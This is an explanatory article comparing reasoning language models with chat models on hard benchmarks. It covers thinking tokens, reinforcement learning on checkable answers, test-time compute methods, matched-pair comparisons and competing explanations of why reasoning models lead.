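# Reasoning models versus non-reasoning models on hard evaluations: what the ranking differences reveal about test-time computation

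## What reasoning models are and how they are tested

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before its final answer. A chat model, or non-reasoning model, is not trained to do this. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Reasoning models have since outscored chat models on most difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming, often by wide margins. Their extra training and the additional computation they do on each question could each contribute to this lead.

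### From tokens to thinking tokens

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a question, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software around it picks a token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of an answer r with T tokens, given a question q, is therefore a product of T single-token probabilities:

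p(r | q) = p(r₁ | q) × p(r₂ | r₁, q) × … × p(r_T | r₁ … r_T₋₁, q)

A language model makes one pass through its network to produce each token, and the size of the network limits what one pass can compute. A model that must give the product of 47 and 83 immediately has to do all the work in the few passes that produce the digits. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and that 47 × 3 is 141, it gets dozens of passes, and the last few only have to add two numbers it has already written. Writing out steps gives the same network more computation per question, and each step can build on the ones before it. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it.

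Thinking tokens are the tokens a reasoning model writes before its final answer. An answer may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*. Special markers usually separate them from the answer so that an interface can hide them. Sebastian Raschka notes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that these markers do not improve accuracy, and that "reasoning" is a technical label that does not imply human-like thought.

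The line between reasoning and non-reasoning models is not sharp. *HYPERTHINK* (Kim, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes thinking mode as a two-stage process in which the model samples a reasoning chain from the question, then samples its response from the question and the chain together. In non-thinking mode, the model samples the response from the question alone. That response can still contain a worked solution before the answer. Google Cloud warns developers that Gemini 2.5 Flash may still produce reasoning-style text when its thinking budget is set to zero. A chat model's score on a mathematics test therefore usually reflects some written working before the answer.

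Models could be prompted to reason in written steps before reasoning models existed. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that large models reasoned in steps and got more answers right when the prompt included a few worked solutions. Eight examples gave Google's PaLM 540B the best score of the time on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. With o1, OpenAI trained the chain of thought itself, and *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed that accuracy rose smoothly with both more training and more time spent thinking. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its full training method along with R1, which was separate from its chat model V3 and always reasoned before answering. A month later Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a single model whose thinking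 users could turn on or off. Alibaba's Qwen3 offered a similar switch. By 2026 adjustable effort settings had largely replaced the switch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five settings for that model, from low to max, and Anthropic's *Effort* lists the same five for Claude Fable 5.2.

### Training on checkable answers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, observed that models such as the original GPT-4 quickly reach diminishing returns when users simply prompt them for longer chains of thought. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers made long chains worthwhile by rewarding a model's own attempts when a program or an answer key confirmed them.

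DeepSeek began with a base model, that is, a model after pre-training on text and before any further training to answer questions or reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure for a first version, R1-Zero. In each training step the model receives 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and writes 16 attempts at each. A program then scores every attempt, by comparing the final answer with the key or by running the code against test cases. (The model also earns a reward for putting its reasoning between the right markers.) The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward r with the rewards of all 16 attempts at the same question:

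A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets A ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one A ≈ −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, within limits on how much one update can change the model. DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps. A question that the model always solves, or never solves, gives no training signal about correctness, because all 16 attempts get the same reward.

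DeepSeek did not directly reward good reasoning, but the model's attempts grew longer during training, and it increasingly rechecked its work and tried alternative approaches. On the 2024 papers of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, its accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Better reasoning per token does not account for the whole rise, because thinking time also grew during training. When DeepSeek raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both the length of the answers and the score jumped.

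R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for the released R1 DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning, a second round of reinforcement learning, and rewards for helpfulness on ordinary requests. Raschka notes that most of today's language models have had some training of this kind, including many that can answer without thinking.

### Ways to spend test-time compute

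A model can spread extra computation across more than one chain. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats all the texts a model could write as a tree, in which every unfinished text is a branching point and every finished answer is a leaf. Methods differ in where on the tree they use their computation.

By default, a reasoning model uses its test-time computation to write one longer chain of thought. This is simple to run, but if the chain starts from a misconception, the model can recover only by correcting it later in the same chain.

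Making many parallel attempts avoids that trap. The system samples several complete answers independently, then chooses one by majority vote or with a second model that scores the candidates. On the 2024 AIME, OpenAI's o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. A vote among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and a learned scoring function choosing among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. All three figures come from the same model, so a chart that shows either of the higher two beside another company's single-attempt score compares procedures as much as models. The method also depends on how well the final answer is chosen. Hariri and colleagues warn that with more candidates, a flawed scoring model has more chances to give a poor answer the highest score.

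Search methods score unfinished chains, extend the promising ones and drop the rest. This wastes less computation on bad starts but risks dropping a start that would have led to the right answer. Many working systems combine these methods, for instance by searching first and then voting on the finished answers.

The usual control for a single chain is a thinking budget, which is either a limit on how many thinking tokens the model may use or an effort setting that influences how many it tends to use. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes *budget forcing*, which imposes a maximum by inserting the end-of-thinking marker, so the model has to give its best answer so far. To impose a minimum, the software blocks that marker and can add the word "Wait", and the model continues thinking. Models learn to follow effort settings in training, and Raschka describes two common methods, which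 developers can combine. They can penalise long answers more heavily when the training prompt specifies low effort, or show the model examples of the desired length for each setting.

Anthropic's *Steering thinking* calls effort "soft guidance", with no guaranteed token count. Anthropic also tells developers that the same effort level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Two models run at "high" may therefore have used very different amounts of test-time compute, so a fair comparison has to count the tokens.

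### The tests

Published comparisons rely on a few tests that a program can grade. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that two independent experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that non-experts with web access and more than half an hour per question scored 34% on the full set of 448 questions. Experts who had or were working towards a PhD scored 65%, and random guessing would score 25%.

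The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students. Each paper has fifteen problems with whole-number answers, so a single problem moves the score by almost seven percentage points. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems by professional mathematicians, sorted into tiers that run up to research level. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 expert-written questions across academic subjects, each with one definite answer.

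The ARC-AGI tests are designed to require no specialist knowledge. In ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

Some of these tests no longer distinguish between the strongest models. LiteLLM, whose software routes requests to other companies' models, lists GPT-6 Astra at 98% on FrontierMath's top tier and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models that have taken several of them, so a model earns a higher value by doing well on the harder ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* defines the scale's units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model,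 at 130 and GPT-5 at medium effort at 150.

Scores also depend on how many tries a model gets. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. A majority vote over the same 16 attempts would probably still return a wrong answer. Identifying the correct attempt requires the answer key, so a high pass@k shows that the model can find a solution, but not that it does so reliably, as a high pass@1 would. A training method can raise pass@1 a great deal without changing pass@k for large k.

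### Matched pairs

Leaderboards rank whole products, so a reasoning model that ranks above a chat model may also differ from it in size, training data, release date and the number of attempts behind the score. Hariri and colleagues raise the same problem with models that have downloadable weights, where two releases can differ at once in training signals, reasoning style, compute budget and method of combining attempts. The gap between them cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

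A matched pair is two versions of a model that differ only, or nearly only, in whether they reason. Comparing them rules out most other explanations for a difference in score. Ideally they share the same weights (the numbers that training sets inside the network), with thinking on in one run and off in the other. Qwen3 allows this. To turn thinking off, the software places an empty thinking section at the start of the response, and the model goes straight to its answer. Size, knowledge and training history are then identical, so a difference in score comes from the thinking phase.

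Both halves of such a pair have had the reasoning training, which may have improved the short answers too, so the difference between them may understate what a reasoning model gains over one that never had that training. Qwen3's developers also trained its non-thinking mode on separate examples, so that mode's scores partly depend on how well they did so. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are a looser pair. They share a base model but had different later training, so the gap between them combines the effects of training and thinking time.

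The cleanest comparison, running the same model with and without reasoning, is becoming harder to make on the best systems. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting without reasoning, although the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do. Anthropic does not let users disable thinking on Claude Opus 5.5 at any effort level. For the strongest models of late 2026, the nearest substitute is to run one model at low and at high effort, which measures the value of more thinking but doesn't show how the model would do with none.

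## How far reasoning models lead on hard benchmarks

### o1 and GPT-4o

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4o, its main chat model at the time. Epoch AI considers GPT-4o the likely predecessor of o1, which would make the two a loosely matched pair. OpenAI tested o1 at its highest thinking setting and also gave scores for o1-preview, the early version released that month. Scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

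| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, vote among 64 attempts | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, vote among 64 attempts | 56.1 | 78.3 | 78.0 |
| MATH (school competition problems), one attempt | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| MMLU (multiple choice in 57 subjects), one attempt | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |

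On the 2024 AIME, o1-preview led GPT-4o by 35 percentage points with one attempt per problem, and by 43 when each model's answer was chosen by a vote among 64 attempts. The two exams contain 30 problems in total, so 35 points is ten or eleven problems. The full o1 led GPT-4o by 65 points with one attempt and by 70 with voting. Voting raised GPT-4o's score by only four points, leaving it 31 points below o1-preview's score with a single attempt.

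On GPQA Diamond, o1-preview led GPT-4o by 22 or 23 points, and nearly all of that lead came from physics and chemistry. With one attempt, o1-preview scored 89.4% in physics against GPT-4o's 59.5%, and 59.9% in chemistry against 40.2%. In biology the scores were 65.9% and 61.6%, a difference of less than one question because there were only 19 biology questions. GPT-4o already scored 88% on MMLU, which left little room for a lead, and o1 did slightly worse there than o1-preview.

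OpenAI also had people compare anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to open-ended requests. The raters preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks, such as personal writing and editing text.

Other early testers had mixed results. The website *Reasoning Model Evaluations*, which collects them, lists large gains on competitive programming and planning puzzles, but no significant gain on several tests in which a model works as an agent with tools. On GAIA, a set of practical questions that require web browsing and other tools, o1-mini scored 37%, GPT-4o 35% and the chat model Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58%. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce computational research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 37.8% and o1-mini 24.4%. Both results are for the smaller o1-mini, so they are weak evidence about the full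 o1 model. The site also warns that the results it collects may overstate the gains, because researchers tend to test reasoning models where they expect an improvement and may not report failures.

### Planning, search and navigation

The AIME and GPQA were also the tests developers quoted most often when they released new models. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft added six other tests in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*. They compared four chat models with five reasoning models and in most cases averaged five runs.

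The researchers built two of the tests. In 3SAT, the model receives a logical formula and has to make each variable true or false so that every clause is true. In the travelling salesman problem, it receives the distances among 6 to 13 cities and has to find the shortest round trip through all of them. A program generated the problems, so a model could not have learned the answers in advance.

On 3SAT, OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini scored 96.1%, o1 88.9% and DeepSeek-R1 81.3%, against 12.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the travelling salesman problem, o3-mini scored 56.4%, while the best chat model, again Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 13.4%. Balachandran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models did so much better on 3SAT because its answers are easier to check. A model can put its values into the formula and check every clause, but confirming that a route is the shortest is as hard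 as finding it.

The calendar test asks for a meeting time that fits everyone's availability and other constraints, such as time zones, priorities and gaps between meetings. o1, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a valid time in at least 80% of cases, while chat models such as GPT-4o did so in fewer than half. The difference looks smaller when constraints are counted individually, because most models met at least 70% of the constraints in a problem. But the chat models often missed a few, and one miss makes the whole answer wrong. o3-mini, the leader on both search problems, did poorly on this test and often did no better than GPT-4o on simple requirements such as the length of the meeting.

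In the maze test, models answered questions about a small maze drawn in text characters, such as how many turns the path takes. o1 and o3-mini scored about 80%. Every other model scored between 40% and 50%, and two reasoning models, R1 and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking, scored below the chat model Llama 3.1 405B. On a related test about the relative positions of places on a map, o1 led with 83.8%, while Gemini 2 Flash Thinking only matched the chat models. In both tests, the differences among reasoning models were as large as their lead over chat models as a category.

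Balachandran and colleagues also measured how much of the lead a chat model could recover with several attempts. When GPT-4o had five attempts at each GPQA Diamond question and needed only one to be correct (pass@5), it came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's single-attempt score. They concluded that simpler training methods might have produced much of the improvement there. That conclusion is doubtful because GPQA questions have four options, so five random guesses would include the right one with probability 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. The best reasoning models scored 76% to 78%.

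On the travelling salesman problem, which has no answer options to guess from, GPT-4o's pass@5 was still almost 35 points below o3-mini's score on a single attempt. With up to 256 tries, GPT-4o's success rate on an easy set of small problems rose from 42% to 95%, nearly matching o1, but it barely changed on a hard set.

### Grid puzzles

The widest relative gaps of 2025 appeared on the ARC-AGI tests. ARC Prize, the foundation behind them, published scores in mid-2025 in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. The chat models in its ARC-AGI-1 table were xAI's Grok 3 at 5.5%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 4.4% and GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest of its family, at zero. The reasoning models ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 60.8% for OpenAI's o3 at high effort. An unreleased preview of o3 had reached 75.7%, at $200 per task.

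Most of the reasoning models in the table also cost far more to run than the chat models. An exception is Grok 3 Mini, a reasoning model that at low effort cost about one cent per task, roughly the same as Grok 3, a larger model that did not reason. Grok 3 Mini scored 16.5%, and Grok 3 scored 5.5%.

On ARC-AGI-2 the chat models scored zero, but the reasoning models did little better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored highest, at 8.6%, and o3 scored 6.5%. A test that is too hard for every model can show only a small lead, whatever the real difference in ability. ARC Prize read the results as a sign that all the reasoning systems shared the same limitations and that further progress would need new ideas. By September 2026 OpenAI had reported 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 for GPT-6 Astra, also a reasoning model.

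### Two trend lines

Single comparisons like these depend on which models someone chose to compare. Epoch AI looked for a change in the whole record of progress. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests which of eight curves best describes each of four measures of capability. The simplest is a straight line, meaning constant progress. Another uses separate lines for reasoning models and chat models. The rest include a line with a single bend and several accelerating curves, one of which reaches infinity on a particular date.

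A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so the researchers scored the curves on prediction. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, they fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict the scores of the next six months. They recorded the error, added the next model to the data, fitted the curves again and repeated this to the end of the record. The error was the root mean square, the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and result:

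error = √( mean of (predicted − actual)² )

They then left out data points one at a time to see whether the winner changed.

The pair of lines predicted best on three of the four measures: the Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics tests, and the time horizon published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models on long tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes 50% of the time. On all three measures, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as chat models had. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that it followed exactly this two-line pattern.

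On the fourth measure, WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code, a single straight line fitted the data best, with no sign of a change when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI offers two possible reasons. One is that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like WeirdML's, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no tools. The other is that only about a year of data predates reasoning models, so the method could have missed a break. The first reason would also limit how far the other three results generalize, because they rest mostly on mathematics and programming, where training on checkable answers works best.

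In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the trends for the Capabilities Index. It fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that had each set a new high for their kind, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and another to 10 chat models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. With t as the number of years since 12 September 2024, the day o1-mini and o1-preview came out, the two lines are approximately:

reasoning models: 137.3 + 14.2 t

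chat models: 132.6 + 6.4 t

Reasoning models started 4.7 points ahead of chat models, which equals about nine months of progress at the chat models' pace. Their faster improvement has a larger effect, widening the gap by almost eight points a year.

The same data include several chat models with a close reasoning counterpart:

| Chat model | Index | Reasoning model | Index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
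| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 129.1 | o1-preview (September 2024) | 135.8 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | 143.6 | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 158.7 | 15.1 |

In the first three pairs, the reasoning version is six or seven points ahead, a little more than the initial jump between the lines. The Qwen3 pair is the cleanest comparison, since Alibaba released both models on the same day and at the same size. The gap for GPT-5.5 is more than twice as large, but Instant is OpenAI's quick-answering version and may differ from GPT-5.5 in more than its reasoning. Instant's score is within a point of the old chat line extended to May 2026. This is consistent with chat models having kept improving at their earlier pace, though one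 model isn't enough to establish that.

### Benchmarks with little or no gain

About a year after o1's release, Epoch AI compared the average scores of paired reasoning and non-reasoning models on every benchmark in its database that had scores for both members of a pair. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks and led by more than five percentage points on most of the others. Epoch AI also estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training compute to match its reasoning counterparts on three mathematics and science tests, a multiple called the compute-equivalent gain.

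Reasoning seemed to help very little on GeoBench and Lech Mazur's Writing benchmark. GeoBench asks for the latitude and longitude where a photograph was taken. The writing benchmark asks for a short piece of fiction and grades how coherent and engaging it is. Epoch AI's explanation is that such tasks are harder to train on. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem but can't check the quality of a story in the same way, and guessing a location depends partly on how well a model interprets images.

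That explanation has exceptions. Reasoning clearly improved scores on VPCT, another benchmark that involves images, and on AidanBench, which scores creative answers to open-ended questions. On AidanBench, o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a chat model known for its writing and probably trained on more compute. Epoch AI still thinks ease of checking matters, but concedes it is hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a particular benchmark.

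The 10% probably understates how often reasoning makes no difference in ordinary use. Benchmarks mostly consist of closed questions whose answers a program can check, because those are easiest to score, and reasoning models do best on that kind of question.

### Where scores stand in late 2026

The best models now score close to the maximum on several of the tests that showed the lead most clearly in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI and ARC Prize published the chat and early reasoning model scores below at the time, and the last column gives GPT-6 Astra's scores from September 2026.

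| Test | Chat model | Early reasoning model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6 (GPT-4o) | 77.3 (o1) | 96.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5.5 (Grok 3) | 60.8 (o3, high) | 98.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0.0 (Grok 3) | 6.5 (o3, high) | 95.0 |

The strongest models' scores on GPQA Diamond are now too close to rank them. OpenAI lists six models between 92.6% and 96.0%, a range of about seven questions. GPT-6 Astra is also close to the maximum on FrontierMath's top tier, but its competitors scored between 73.2% and 87.8%, so that test still separates models. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depends partly on the harness, the software around a model in a test, because OpenAI changed two of its settings. Humanity's Last Exam leaves more room for improvement, with Claude Fable 5.1 scoring 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra 57.2% when both used tools. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page comparing that model with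 others, lists the best scores so far as 83% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and 94% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge.

The best score on the Capabilities Index is now 173. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) identifies those two models as the leaders. Rankings vary by subject. Two months earlier, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on the index's mathematics benchmarks but 164 on its software benchmarks, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. A model's score also changes between editions of the data, so comparisons are most meaningful within a single edition. Claude Opus 4.5 had 150.0 in September's figures and has 152 on its own page.

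None of these leading models is chat-only. In Epoch AI's data, a reasoning model has set every new overall record since September 2024. GPT-4.5, the last chat model to set a record among chat models, was five points behind o1 when it came out in February 2025. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities* reproduces Anthropic's guidance to developers that thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5. Companies still sell quick models that think little or not at all, but as cheaper alternatives to their best ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* has a separate category for models without extended reasoning, and its examples, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, are both from February 2025.

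### Why leaderboards cannot isolate the cause

Any leaderboard from late 2026 compares new reasoning models with old chat models, so part of the gap is due to age. Claude Fable 5 scored 25 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the Capabilities Index, but it came out 15 months later. If chat models had kept improving at their earlier pace, they would have gained about eight of those points in that time.

The remaining difference has several possible causes. Epoch AI names three changes that came within the same few months: developers used much more reinforcement learning after pre-training, models began to write thinking tokens, and companies let models use more computation on each question. A chart of scores over time shows only their combined effect. Epoch AI also sorted the models roughly, counting every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, including some, such as Llama 4 Maverick,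 that ARC Prize treats as plain language models. This makes little difference to the trend lines, which use only record-setting models, but it means that the line for chat models stops in February 2025. That line shows how fast chat models improved while companies were still putting their best resources into them, not how good a chat model built with the money and data of 2026 would be.

Entries on the same chart can have very different test-time budgets. The o3 preview cost more than 20,000 times as much per ARC-AGI-1 task as Grok 3. Time and cost also vary with a single model's effort setting. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measured GPT-6 Astra at 3.6 minutes and $1.42 per task on its lowest effort setting, and at 22.2 minutes and $6.24 on its highest. OpenAI publishes GPT-6 Astra's best score at any effort setting, and the best setting may differ from one test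 to the next. In the Microsoft study, chat models were limited to 4,096 tokens per answer, while R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use 65,536. The limit may not have lowered the chat models' scores much, since on olympiad mathematics they wrote about the same amount however hard the problem was.

Benchmarks can also inflate the scores of one type of model more than the other. In the Microsoft study, Llama 3.1 405B scored 40% on AIME papers from 1983 to 2024 but 1% on the new 2025 papers, while o1 lost seven points. This suggests that exposure to old problems during training had hidden part of reasoning models' lead.

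Some comparisons control for one or more of these causes. The two Qwen3 models are the same age and size, and the two Grok models cost roughly the same per task. In both pairs, the reasoning model was still well ahead. ARC Prize's charts draw a line through one model's scores at different reasoning levels, and these lines usually flatten as thinking time grows.

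## Four explanations of the lead

Researchers disagree about what produced most of the reasoning models' lead. Some credit the extra computation a model uses while answering, and others credit its earlier training. Still others attribute the lead to developers training and testing these models mostly on subjects where a program can check the answer. Some evaluators argue that a model has no single rank to explain, because its score depends on how much computation the test allows. These positions overlap, and some people hold more than one.

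### Thinking time as a substitute for size

Before o1, the main way to raise a model's scores was to pre-train a larger one on more text. OpenAI presented thinking time as another route, and said the limits on scaling it differ substantially from those on pre-training. A developer pays for pre-training once, before anyone uses the model, while thinking time costs money only when it is used and can go to the questions that need it. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, three of the model's developers discuss discovering strong "scaling laws" for test-time compute, which are regular relationships between the computation used on a question and the score.

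Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, put the idea in exact terms a month before o1 appeared. They asked what a developer should do with a budget M times larger: pre-train a model with M times as many weights, or keep the small model and let it compute for longer on each answer. Let N be the number of weights, D_pre the number of tokens the model reads in pre-training, and D_ans the number it writes in all its later use. Two standard approximations give the number of arithmetic operations:

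pre-training: X = 6 × N × D_pre

answering: Y = 2 × N × D_ans

A model M times larger costs M times as much on both counts, or M(X + Y). A developer who keeps the small model pays X for pre-training and can put all the rest into answering. Setting X + kY equal to M(X + Y) gives the factor k by which the small model can increase its computation per answer for the same total:

k = M + 3 × (M − 1) × D_pre / D_ans

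Snell and colleagues compared a small model with one about 14 times larger, keeping the total compute for pre-training and inference equal. If the small model will generate only 0.16 times as many tokens as it was pre-trained on, it can use about 258 times its usual compute on each answer. If it will generate 22 times as many, it can use about 16 times its usual compute. Extra thinking time is therefore a much better use of compute for a model that answers few questions than for one with millions of users.

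With the totals matched in this way, the small model could beat the large one on questions it sometimes got right without help. Snell and colleagues measured difficulty relative to the model by sampling 2,048 answers to each question and sorting the questions into five groups by the share of correct answers. On the hardest group, extra thinking time helped very little, and a larger model was the better use of computation. They expected thinking time to help most when a model already has the knowledge a question requires and the hard part is drawing inferences from it.

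ARC Prize makes a stronger claim in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced its benchmark of games. It argues that a base model can only recall patterns from its training text and interpolate between them, so it will fail on an unfamiliar puzzle, however easy the puzzle and however large the model. On this account, thinking time is more than an efficient substitute for size, because it lets a model adapt to something it has not seen. The foundation's main evidence is that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low through years of growth in pre-training and rose sharply only with o1 and o3.

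That history doesn't show the separate effects of thinking time and training, because o1 and o3 changed both. Snell and colleagues' method also relied on training. They found that simply prompting a model to revise its answers did not work, so they first fine-tuned one model to revise answers and another to judge individual steps.

### Training that makes good solutions more likely

Other researchers attribute most of the lead to training, but think the training gave the model no new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes a model more likely to write correct solutions that its base model could already write.

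Their argument is that training mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, because a question it never solves gives no signal about correctness. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training takes 16 attempts at each question, as DeepSeek's did. The chance that any of the 16 is right is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. A problem that the model solves half the time gives a signal almost every time.

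Reinforcement learning has taken other systems far beyond their starting point. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned to play Go from scratch and kept improving with no explicit ceiling. Yue and colleagues point to two differences with language models. First, a language model chooses from its whole vocabulary at every token, so there are vastly more possible texts than possible games, and a model starting from scratch would almost never find a correct solution to reward. Second, developers therefore start from a pre-trained model, which already tends to make sensible attempts. Training then keeps the model close to its existing patterns, because attempts that depart far from them are usually nonsense and earn no reward, which makes them rarer still.

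A language model gives some probability to almost any text and would eventually produce any solution by chance, so "could already write" has to mean within a practical number of attempts. Yue and colleagues allowed between 128 and 1,024 in their mathematics experiments. Within that many attempts, their base models caught up with the trained versions and often passed them. They present this bound on what training can add as a property of the methods of early 2025. Better exploration might remove it, as might training in which a model acts repeatedly in an environment and learns from the response. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, might also remove it, because it can introduce reasoning that the model would not have produced itself. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, still describe whether training can exceed the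 bound as an open question and find that coverage grows on some tasks and shrinks on others.

If the benefit lies in the trained weights, a model might not need to write out all its thinking to get it. Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* by filling the thinking section in advance with a sentence saying that the thinking was finished, so that the model went straight to its written solution. With similar numbers of tokens, the model often did better this way than with its usual thinking, and the advantage grew when it could make several attempts. Ma and colleagues conclude that the thinking process "is not necessarily required for high performance" and recommend using the saved tokens for parallel attempts. This is compatible with Snell and colleagues' 2024 paper, which also recommends using test-time compute where it is most effective.

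The case for training has two gaps. Ma and colleagues' model still wrote a step-by-step solution, so it skipped the search and rechecking but not all of the reasoning. It also gained its reasoning ability through distillation, when DeepSeek trained it on R1's output. According to Yue and colleagues, distillation can add abilities that reinforcement learning does not. A distilled model's ability to skip its thinking is therefore weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning only strengthens what a base model can already do.

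### Knowledge and checkable answers

A third explanation concerns the subjects in which reasoning models do well. In its review of that year's results, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that AI could already automate a kind of task reliably if the base model knew enough about the subject and the task provided feedback on whether an answer was right. The foundation calls subjects that meet the second condition "verifiable domains". Mathematics and programming meet both conditions.

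The foundation finds the knowledge condition strange, because people can reason well about things they know little about. If reasoning in these models depends on knowledge, their uneven abilities largely reflect where developers have invested. Collecting expert knowledge and building automatic checkers are expensive, so on this account gains should come first where companies expect a return, as they did in programming. The foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), repeats that reasoning performance is "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage".

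Checking can matter during training, where it supplies the reward. It can also matter while a model is answering, because the model can correct a mistake only if it can tell that it has made one. The Microsoft researchers suggested that the second role is why reasoning models did better on logical formulas than on shortest routes.

Epoch AI holds a milder version of this view. It expects the returns to stay largest in mathematics and programming but also to spread to other fields, and it cites OpenAI's work for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which included general techniques for training on tasks that are hard to verify. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, is more doubtful about the spread. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model impressive but expected it to perform best in verifiable domains and to have "loads of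 problems with open-ended real world tasks". He thought the key question was how robust its new abilities are, and he labelled his assessment very tentative.

GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 counts against part of this explanation. In March 2026 the best systems scored below 1% on these games, which their designers tried to make unlike any existing game. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. If reasoning depended strictly on knowledge of the subject, games with unfamiliar rules should have stayed difficult. The checking condition fits the result better, because a player finds out immediately when it has won a level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals,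 unlike much of the real world.

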